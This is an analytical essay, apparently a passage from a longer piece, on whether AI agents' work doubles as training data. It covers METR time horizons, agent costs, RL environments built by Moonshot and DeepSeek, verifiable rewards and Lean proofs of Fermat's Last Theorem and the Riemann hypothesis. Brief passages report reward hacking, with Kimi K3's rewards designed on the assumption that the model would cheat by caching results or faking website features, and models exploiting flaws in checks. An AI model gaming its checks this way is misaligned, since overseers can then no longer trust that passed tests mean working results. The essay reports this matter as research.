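METR's data also show that treating errors as independent is too simple. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Many of its failures therefore weren't accidental slips, but happened because the task required something it could not do at all, so more care at each step would not have helped.

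Two statistical checks examine how reliable these numbers are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added uncertainty about how long the tasks take people to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. So it was much easier for models to advance from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of the trend therefore probably exaggerates how fast models were improving, but this matters less for the recent horizons of several hours.

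A bigger problem is that METR's original tasks are neater than most paid work, because they come with complete instructions and a program can score the result. METR looked at work that needs more judgment for its November 2026 update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the results. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

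*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar criticism using data from AI companies' own staff. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for badly specified tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI, far short of OpenAI's "several days". Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This is partly because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who already knows it might work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, due to the messiness of real work.

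### What agents are doing

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that chips' capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of an agent's work as a year earlier. The estimate is based on chip sales and performance, so it measures what the chips can do, not how people used them. The same capacity can also produce rollouts for training.

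Epoch AI's June newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), provides more direct evidence of demand. It reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If so, serving customers takes chips away from training, as Gwern's argument requires.

Two large software projects show what customers can get from agents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude rewrote Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, in Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), one engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the project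 would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

If that team had been five people who each cost $200,000 a year, it would have cost $1 million to $2 million. On those assumptions, the AI bill was 6% to 12% of the human cost. Redwood recommends this comparison, but it leaves out the salaries that GitHub still paid.

Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well. The old program already specifies what the new one should do, so the agent can run both and compare them, and it doesn't have to decide what is worth building. These two projects show that agents can do very large tasks when success is easy to check, but not that they can do most large tasks.

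### Who would pay for a slightly better answer?

Gwern doubted that many customers would pay exponentially more for slightly better results, and for some uses that doubt is plainly justified. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one visual puzzle. Ord's ten-year-old could solve it in a couple of minutes, and hiring someone online would probably cost less than $5.

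On a long task, a slightly better model may succeed where a worse one fails. Suppose a repair needs 100 steps. One agent costs $1 per attempt and gets 98% of steps right, while another costs $10 and gets 99.9% right. If an automatic test can tell whether the repair worked, the customer should run the cheaper agent until it succeeds, which takes between seven and eight attempts on average and costs about $7.50, compared with about $11 for the more expensive agent.

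Suppose an engineer must spend fifteen minutes, worth $25, checking each attempt. A successful repair then costs about $196 with the cheap agent and $39 with the expensive one. Gwern's objection is therefore strongest where checking is cheap, and weaker for the many jobs in which a person has to read the result. Rerunning the cheap agent also works less well in practice than this calculation assumes, since GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt.

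METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of what a better model is worth to a professional. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. At $100 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved would be worth $360. This was a pilot with one task whose goal was easy to measure, but a $360 saving would pay for many tokens.

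The gain is much smaller in everyday use. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Zvi judged that Anthropic's best public model would not be noticeably better than its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended the more expensive model for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic also advises customers to use Opus 5.5 for most tasks. Gwern may therefore be right about most users but wrong about revenue, if a minority with long tasks buys most of the tokens.

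### Few firms see an effect on profits

If agents save customers so much money, more companies should be reporting higher profits. In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share had not grown.

This figure covers AI in general, including chatbots that summarise meetings, so it is a poor measure of agents. It also counts companies regardless of how much they gain, so it would stay at 37% if every company already in that group doubled its gains. A developer's revenue can grow for some time before its customers' profits do, because companies pay for trials and for reorganising their work before they see any savings. But they won't keep paying forever without a return. The survey is a serious objection to the idea that agents have already changed how most companies work, but it doesn't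 support the idea that training data is worth more.

Epoch AI's trial of agents on its own work suggests one reason for the slow progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A company whose agents fall short of its standard still has to pay someone to check and finish their work.

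## The case that agent work is itself the training data

Like agents, new employees often fall short of a company's standard, but most of them improve by doing the job. If agents could improve in the same way, every task would be both a product and training data, and there would be little point in asking which it was.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that the next source of training data should be experience, meaning the record of what an agent did and what happened as a result. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human writing that could still improve a strong model, and that this writing can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal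 proofs by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also argue that any fixed recipe for producing synthetic data soon stops helping, because the agent outgrows it. Gwern's plan avoids this problem, since each new model produces the data for the next. The main difference is that Gwern saw serving customers as competing with training for chips, while many of Silver and Sutton's agents learn from the people they serve. One is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep, exercise and diet for months. Its reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's satisfaction would adjust how the reward is calculated. Silver and Sutton call such rewards "grounded" because they measure consequences. By contrast, an expert who only reads and rates the assistant's advice will mark down a good idea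 they don't appreciate.

Their definition of learning is loose, though. In a footnote, they count an agent as learning if it adapts to feedback within its context, even when its weights never change. A health assistant that only kept notes on one user would qualify, even though those notes wouldn't improve the next model.

According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that will pursue this idea, with first-round funding reported at about $1 billion. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) take a similar view, describing agents' data as "earned" through trial and error.

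In *Entry #3*, a hostile blog post about the essay, Sans accuses Silver and Sutton of dismissing profound challenges and relying on speculative terms. The accusation is partly fair about rewards. The essay lists likes, visits and profit among the signals an agent could learn from, and an agent can raise all of these in ways its user would hate. Letting users correct the reward helps, but it brings back some of the human judgment that Silver and Sutton hoped to get beyond. They also concede that earlier reinforcement learning mastered simulators with clear rewards but failed to extend to open-ended, real problems. Whether agents can solve such problems depends a good deal on what they practise on.

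### How an agent practises

*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes software that could turn repairs like the time-zone one into training data without human intervention. The software starts a set of sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers, each holding a copy of the faulty program. It installs a scaffold in each one to run the model in a loop. A relay passes requests to the model and records the entire interaction. When the agent finishes, a verifier scores the result, and the software sends the rollout and its score to the training program.

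The training program then adjusts the weights, often by comparing attempts at the same task, as DeepSeek did for R1. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training agents to use tools, makes eight attempts at each task. The next round starts with the updated model.

The alternative is to train the model to imitate demonstrations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* says this works badly for long tasks because good demonstrations are hard to label and are tied to particular versions of tools, so they go out of date. With reinforcement learning, the agent finds its own way to the answer, and the developer only has to check that the answer is right.

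Models now practise on an enormous scale. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion weights. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a walkthrough of the technical report, Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes for training and evaluation. They started from about 1.5 million different saved states, an average of about 34 sandboxes per state. Moonshot's training software can also reproduce several commercial scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. The model can therefore practise in the same kind of program that a customer would later use to run it, so training can closely resemble deployment.

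### Making the environments

To practise a task such as booking flights, an agent needs an environment, which consists of a sandbox, its tools, the task and a verifier. Developers don't have enough of these, and *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) calls the shortage of checkable environments a critical bottleneck. Real environments are hard to obtain because of cost, complexity, privacy and restricted access, according to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers an earlier Moonshot model unrelated to K2-Horizon.

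Moonshot trained Kimi K2 partly on transcripts of agents doing simulated work. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools and used models to create over 20,000 others, in fields from financial trading to robot control. It then generated thousands of agents with different instructions and tools, and gave them tasks with written criteria for success. One model simulated the customer. A simulator stood in for the tools, tracked what the agent had already changed, and sometimes returned a partial failure. Another model judged the result, and Moonshot used only the successful transcripts for supervised fine-tuning. Because a simulated tool may not behave like a real one, the team used real sandboxes for programming, where it could run the code and its tests.

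For its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, DeepSeek used mostly real tools but few real requests:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Where the tasks came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General office and planning work | 4,417 | Simulated | Written by models |

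The general tasks are the most inventive. In one, the agent has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and the price of the hotel determines the second day's limits on meals and tickets. Finding a plan that meets every condition is hard, but a short program can check whether a plan does.

An agent built these environments as well. It gathered data, wrote tools for using them, and proposed an easy task, a program to solve it, and a program to check the solution. The solving program could use only the tools, so it couldn't look up the answer directly in the database. The agent then gradually made the task harder, adding tools when needed. DeepSeek kept a task only if V3.2 solved it at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that had generated them succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%, so the agent could evidently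 write tasks that it usually couldn't solve.

*K2-Horizon* describes a system that automates one more step. Given only the name of a field, such as flight booking, the system builds the tools and a map of how they depend on each other. For instance, if a booking tool needs a flight number, the map links it to the search tool that supplies one. The system creates each task by tracing a path through this map, so a task can't call for a tool that doesn't exist. A second collection of tasks is based on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and uses only live tools that return real data.

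Agent work is training data in the most literal sense when the agent's task is to produce material for training another model. In *EnvFactory*, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking designed, built and checked environments for this purpose, and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba produced transcripts in them.

This is also quite different from what Silver and Sutton had in mind. An invented customer who complains to an agent about an invented airline is limited to what an older model had already learned about customers and airlines. If the simulator misrepresents how people behave, the agent will learn to handle the simulator rather than real people. Even a real test can reward the wrong thing. Moonshot designed Kimi K3's rewards on the assumption that the model would cheat. It penalised programs that looked fast only because they had stored earlier results, and gave no reward for websites that faked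 the requested features.

### One verdict for an hour's work

Long tasks have a further problem, which is that the agent does a great deal of work for very little feedback. Suppose it writes 50 tokens a second for an hour, or 180,000 tokens, and then passes or fails. If its chance of passing is *p*, the verdict carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is never more than one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. In pre-training, the same 180,000 tokens would give the program 180,000 predictions to correct. Even short mathematics problems do much better, because at 5,000 tokens each the agent could attempt 36 of them and get 36 verdicts.

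The method used for R1 also needs at least one success and one failure in each group. With eight attempts per task, the chance of getting both is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸, which gives:

| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Groups of eight with mixed results | Hours of agent work per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 99% | 8 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% | 104 |

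Hard tasks are the most worth learning, but at a 1% success rate the developer pays for over a hundred hours of work to get one useful comparison. Moonshot therefore selected moderately difficult problems for much of Kimi K2's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's rule required only one success in 100 attempts, which let in tasks from the bottom row of the table, at least early in training.

Even a group with both successes and failures doesn't show which of the 180,000 tokens mattered. In the simplest version of the method, every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit. If the agent upgraded a library for no reason, undid the upgrade and then found the fault, training makes the upgrade slightly more likely too. Pointless upgrades also occur in failed attempts, so the error averages out, but this requires more attempts.

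Chips also stand idle if the whole batch waits for the slowest attempt, since some attempts finish in minutes and others take hours. Moonshot pauses the unfinished attempts once a set fraction is done, updates the weights and resumes those attempts in the next round. A resumed attempt may then start under one version of the model and finish under another, which the training method has to correct for.

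The signal is still useful. Whether a repair that nobody has tried before works is information that no web page contains, and R1-Zero's large improvement on the AIME came from rewards nearly as simple. But learning from such infrequent feedback on long tasks takes a lot of compute, so developers look for ways to do it only once. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine separate versions of Kimi K3, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of effort, then distilled them into a single model. During distillation, the final model generated its own rollouts and the matching specialist in effect graded every token, which gave the final model more frequent feedback than the specialists had received.

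The resulting agent was close to the best. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 also had better pre-training than its predecessor, so we can't tell from the score how much the 51 million sandboxes contributed.

### Do customers' sessions feed training?

Rollouts are expensive, so developers could save money by using the ones customers have already paid for. When an agent spends an hour repairing a customer's program, the developer gets a rollout on a real fault without running extra inference.

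A record of an agent's work for a customer usually lacks a score. The customer may accept the repair without testing it, or reject it because the plan has changed. The record also usually covers only one attempt, since an agent normally does a customer's job once, while the group comparison needs several attempts from the same starting point. To get more attempts, the developer would have to copy the customer's code and data into a sandbox and run the job again, which few businesses would welcome.

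Short tasks avoid most of these problems. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was training the model behind its editing suggestions on whether users accepted them, and releasing new versions during the day to gather fresh responses. In this case, ordinary use of the product supplies the training data. But users can judge a suggestion in a moment, and Cursor gets an enormous number of these judgments, while an hour-long agent task yields one at best.

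Contracts keep much of the most valuable work out of reach anyway. The main developers' policies in 2025 all distinguished between individuals and businesses:

- **OpenAI** could train on conversations from individual ChatGPT plans unless the user opted out. It did not train on data from business plans or from its programming interface unless the customer opted in.
- **Anthropic** announced in August 2025 that it would ask users of its individual plans to let it train on new chats and coding sessions, with the permission switched on in advance. Its business plans and programming interface were exempt.
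- **Google** could use what people typed into the free version of its Gemini programming interface to improve its products, but not what they typed into the paid version.

Gwern had raised this point in January 2025 to explain why it was surprising that OpenAI released o1-pro, the most expensive version of o1, at all. Businesses presumably accounted for most of its use, their sessions were exempt from training unless they opted in, and it was unclear whether OpenAI trained on the rest. OpenAI's policy settles part of this, because it treated ChatGPT Pro, which included o1-pro, as an individual plan. Anthropic's change weakens the point further, because a professional programmer who pays for a personal plan counts as a consumer, and their coding sessions are the kind of record an agent could learn from.

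Gwern still seems right about most valuable work. A bank that has an agent rewrite its payment system will do so under a business contract. Developers have also shown that they can manage without such customers, since DeepSeek took none of V3.2's agent tasks from users' requests. The documented cases therefore support a narrower claim than Silver and Sutton's, which is that agents learn by doing tasks, but mostly tasks whose results nobody needed.

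Doing tasks as agents and making training data also need the same limited supply of chips. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after the launch because it was short of computing power.

### Findings that would separate the views

The case depends largely on whether practice at one kind of work improves performance on others. DeepSeek tested this by training an early version of V3.2 with reinforcement learning on only the simulated general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use tests set in environments it had never seen. Another version, given reinforcement learning only on programming and web search, did not improve on those tests.

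That supports Gwern's doubt about whether skill at programming carries over to booking plane tickets. It also suggests training agents on tasks closer to booking plane tickets. If this pattern holds generally, developers will need new environments for every line of work, and training will look like ordinary product development, where a company trains its agent in bookkeeping because it wants to sell bookkeeping. If practice on agent tasks also improved mathematics or medical advice, any sufficiently varied work would help build a better general model, and the case for treating rollouts as training data would be much stronger. DeepSeek's experiment can't show whether practice carries over that far, because all three tests involved using tools.

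It would also help to train one copy of a model on customers' sessions and another on the same number of invented tasks. Silver and Sutton should expect the first copy to perform better, since customers' sessions have real consequences. If the two performed equally well, a developer could stop serving the public without hurting its training, though it would lose revenue.

How much a new model can learn from an older model's transcripts remains uncertain. In Gwern's account, one model produces transcripts and the next trains on them. NVIDIA's Nemotron experiment found some value in such transcripts. But Moonshot had Kimi K3 write its own attempts even during distillation, when it could have copied nine expert teachers. If new models learn much more from their own attempts than from an older model's, transcripts lose most of their value once the model that wrote them is replaced, and each generation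 has to do the work again.

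## Learning from self-made data when answers can be checked

Gwern's plan depends on knowing which transcripts reached the right answer. In the January 2025 discussion, another commenter asked how OpenAI could know that, and who came up with the problems. The commenter argued that if a model judged its own answers, training could never take it beyond what it already knew. They also suspected that people had written the questions and answers behind o1 and o3, and that OpenAI would need people to write harder and harder ones. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers, might be a thousand times harder than anything people could write an answer for, the commenter said, and in that case this type of training would never solve it at any scale.

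Twenty-two months later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. It is unclear which step of the commenter's argument was wrong. Perhaps people don't need to supply the answers, or perhaps a model that practises on problems with known answers can then solve much harder ones. The mathematician may also have supplied whatever the model lacked.

### One round of training

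The basic procedure is short:

1. Collect problems whose answers a program can check.
2. Have the model attempt each problem several times, writing out its reasoning.
3. Check the final answers and discard the attempts that got them wrong.
4. Train the model to reproduce the remaining attempts, including the reasoning.
5. Return to step 2 with the improved model.

This resembles the cycle behind AlphaGo Zero, except that the better player to imitate is the model itself with its failures removed.

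Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced a well-known version for language models in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, a few worked examples of reasoning. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the right answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 72.5%, compared with 60% when they trained it on the answers alone. A fine-tuned GPT-3, with 30 times as many weights, did about as well. Each question had only five options, so some of the reasoning they kept must have reached the right answer by luck.

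Suppose a developer has a model make 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, and 10% of the attempts succeed. That gives about 1,600 correct attempts out of 16,000. If the problems are all equally hard, the model has a 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, chance of solving each one at least once, so the training set covers about 815 problems.

Real problems vary in difficulty, and the same 10% average could come from this mixture:

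| Problems | Success rate per attempt | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 easy | 60% | 1,440 | 150 |
| 100 medium | 10% | 160 | about 81 |
| 750 hard | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Three-quarters of the problems contribute nothing to the training set, and nine-tenths of the set now consists of solutions to the easiest problems, which the model could usually solve already.

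Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, found this kind of imbalance when they trained three Qwen2.5 models on medical exam questions. Even the largest model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of about 8,300 questions. To get solutions to some of the hard questions, they searched the failed attempts for ones where the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. They cut the reasoning at that point and had the model answer immediately. Like STaR's hints, this uses the answer key to get a solution the model didn't find unaided. They also filtered out repetitive reasoning, because training on it made the models less accurate and more long-winded.

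Training on the first batch may be enough to make the hard problems easier. If it raises the success rate on 100 of them from 0% to 5%, the next round should solve about 56 of them at least once, and those solutions are added to the training set. If the success rate on hard problems stays at zero, further rounds only make the model better at problems it can already solve.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind R1, does much the same thing with weighted updates. The simple procedure gives every correct attempt a weight of 1 and every wrong one a weight of 0. R1's advantage formula gives other weights. If a fraction *p* of the attempts at a problem are correct, the weights are

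+√((1 − *p*)/*p*) for a correct attempt and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a wrong one.

R1's formula gives a correct attempt a weight of 3 when the success rate is 10%, but only about 0.8 when it is 60%. Under simple filtering, each easy problem in the table contributes six times as many correct attempts as each medium one, but under R1's formula those attempts have less than twice the total weight. R1's formula also uses the wrong attempts. The program updates the model after every batch, so the attempts always come from a nearly current version. But the 750 hard problems contribute nothing, because all their attempts earn the same reward.

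### Models that write the problems

The model can also write the problems, as long as something else determines the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) took this furthest in *Absolute Zero*, where a single model wrote programming exercises and then solved them, starting from one trivial program. The model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that the exercise works and the solution is right.

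The model's reward for writing an exercise is 1 minus its own success rate at solving it, or zero if it always fails or always succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for exercises it can only just solve. This training raised the average mathematics score of a coding model with 7 billion weights by about 15 points, even though none of the exercises came from mathematics benchmarks.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the same idea to questions about cause and effect, where correct answers are especially scarce. For example, nobody can observe how big a patient's tumour would have been on a different drug, but a program can calculate this for an invented world. A model writes a Python program, one variable at a time, in which some variables affect others. To answer a what-if question, the researchers change one value and run the program again. The model in training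 has to answer these questions with the resulting value of every variable, so a lucky guess about one variable earns no credit.

The models trained mostly on variables with meaningless names, but they also got better at causal questions about medicine. In one experiment, a model improved by training on programs it had written itself, though only for a single round.

Both studies use Python as the outside check, which can't check everything that matters. Python can compute what an invented drug does to an invented patient, but not whether the program resembles any real drug. The check is also weaker when CauSim describes a program in ordinary English, because a model then has to translate the description back into code to confirm that it still matches the program. Models are not very reliable at this kind of translation. When Astorga and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B turn a published scale for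 stroke severity into a program, it succeeded in 52 of 100 trials when it wrote one variable at a time, and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once.

The commenter was therefore wrong that people had to write the questions and answers, at least for programming. A developer can produce as many exercises as it likes this way, but an interpreter can't check whether they teach anything useful.

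### Learning from a stronger model

Synthetic data can also come from a stronger model. Yang and colleagues still call training on such data self-improvement, as long as the process repeats and runs without people. But this doesn't explain how the best model could get better, which is what the commenter asked. A weak model that catches up with its teacher shows only that developers can copy an ability, and the company with the strongest model has no better teacher to copy from.

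Copying a stronger model takes less compute than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried both on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the original model on examples from R1, it solved 72.6%.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer examples in *s1*. They chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions, collected reasoning for them from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned another 32-billion-weight Qwen model for 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, then to 57% when a program made it continue reasoning each time it was about to stop early. A thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights, and it learned from the examples to reason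 at length.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to do without the stronger teacher by using two copies of the same model. The student gets only the problem, while the teacher also gets a verified solution and assigns probabilities to each next token as the student works. An earlier version of the method kept the teacher fixed, and that teacher was bad at helping the student recover from mistakes. When the student had reached a wrong answer, the teacher gave an average probability of 94.5% to stopping there. Where the student had started to reconsider with a word such as "Wait", the teacher gave that word a probability of only 22%.

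Yin and colleagues instead updated the teacher along with the student, and also trained the student on shorter versions of its own correct solutions. On four competition mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 66%, compared with about 30% for the earlier method. The title calls this recursive self-improvement, but the training used 14,717 problems with verified solutions, so the commenter could fairly ask who would supply more problems and how hard they would be.

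### New abilities or better odds?

The s1 result suggests that this kind of training may draw out abilities that a model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers make a larger number of attempts *n*, count the correct ones *c*, and calculate

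pass@k = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*).

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* are all wrong.

Suppose a test has 100 problems, and a model solves each of them on 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves 70 of them on 60% of attempts and never solves the other 30. Their average scores would be:

| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
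|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 16 | 56% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

Customers would much prefer the trained model. But training has not let it solve any problem that was previously beyond it, and it can no longer solve 30 that it once could.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, let models solve additional problems.

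One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. A program that picks at random among four options will be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. Competition problems with numerical answers are harder to guess, but a model can still reach the right number through bad reasoning. The commenter had noticed this in o1, which got the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every problem in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore had another model grade the reasoning as well as the answer. By this standard, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME however many attempts they allowed. That result depends on the grader's accuracy, but the objection is strong, because an original model that gets 1 answer in 100 right may never have solved the problem.

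Another reply, from NVIDIA's *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), was that earlier experiments had trained for too short a time on too few kinds of problem. The researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture that included logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the original model failed every attempt and the trained one succeeded reliably. Gains in mathematics, where the original was already good, were much smaller when both models were allowed many attempts. The two sides may therefore partly be describing different cases, since a model has more to learn on tasks it saw little of in pre-training.

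The 2026 result from Meta doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or strengthens existing ones. Yin and colleagues review several studies which suggest that it amplifies habits some models already had, such as checking and backtracking. Their own improvement from 30% to 66% may be another example. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-8B to reason at length in its "thinking" mode, and the Meta team ran the model with that mode off, so their training may have restored much of an existing ability. The team also reported average accuracy across 12 attempts, which can't distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one.

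For long problems, the distinction matters little in practice, because small errors compound just as they do in an agent's tasks. A model that gets 98% of steps right will complete a 1,000-step proof about once in 600 million attempts, while one that gets 99.9% right will succeed 37% of the time. The first model can in principle find the proof, but it succeeds too rarely to be useful. Training that only makes each step more reliable can therefore produce proofs that the model would almost never have found before, and a developer can use them as training data in the next round.

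### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked without an answer key. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes out every step of a proof, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms or earlier results. The commenter accepted that this would work but thought OpenAI wasn't doing it, because a model trained on formal proofs wouldn't make so many reasoning errors.

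Gwern replied that it was too early for strict rules. Out of 1,000 attempts, a developer might get one useful transcript by accepting any route to the right answer, and none by insisting on a valid Lean proof. The developer could start with the loose rule and add the strict one once the model improved. Even translating known mathematics into Lean was difficult at the time. One participant who had expected it to be easy tried two months later to translate the solution to a single integral using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave up.

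In August 2026, Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic reported that dozens of agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as much as Mathlib, the main community library of checked mathematics. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The run succeeded after they started using a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove next.

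The map also shows where problems can come from, which the commenter had asked. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, and the finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, each of which is a problem with a verified solution.

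The feedback was frequent too. Claude generated about 6 billion tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem. The proof also contains about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and including them lowers the average to about 11,000 tokens per result. An agent that works for an hour and then passes or fails gets far less guidance.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Agents could waste a lot of work on a statement that was false as written, so other agents usually checked it first. Anthropic reported that these checks caught several false statements early.

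People had already worked out the proof that Claude followed. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a multi-year project to do the same job. He explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude had followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument instead of the modern proof he was using. Claude also adapted 106 files from earlier human projects, including Buzzard's. The run is strong evidence that a model can break a known proof into thousands of checkable problems and solve them, but it gives little evidence about problems that nobody has solved.

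Anthropic described work by an already trained model, "a general-purpose internal research model" about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, and did not explain how it trained the model, so this also wasn't an example of the training procedure. Anthropic published the finished proof, so any developer can now train on it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof to translate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

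The volunteers first confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. They used an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Such precautions would be just as useful in training, because a model rewarded for passing a check tends to find any flaw in it.

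None of this required anyone to know the answer beforehand. So, contrary to the commenter's assumption, people don't have to supply correct answers for problems that can be stated in Lean. For example, a developer could put the Riemann hypothesis in a training set, with a nearly perfect verifier, without having a proof.

But it would have been useless for training, because every attempt would have failed, as with the 750 hard problems in the example. A model has to work up to such a problem through easier ones. A weaker form of the commenter's argument therefore still holds, since developers need a series of problems that leads towards the answer, even if they don't need the answer itself. The Fermat run shows that agents can create such a series when people have already worked out how to reach the answer.

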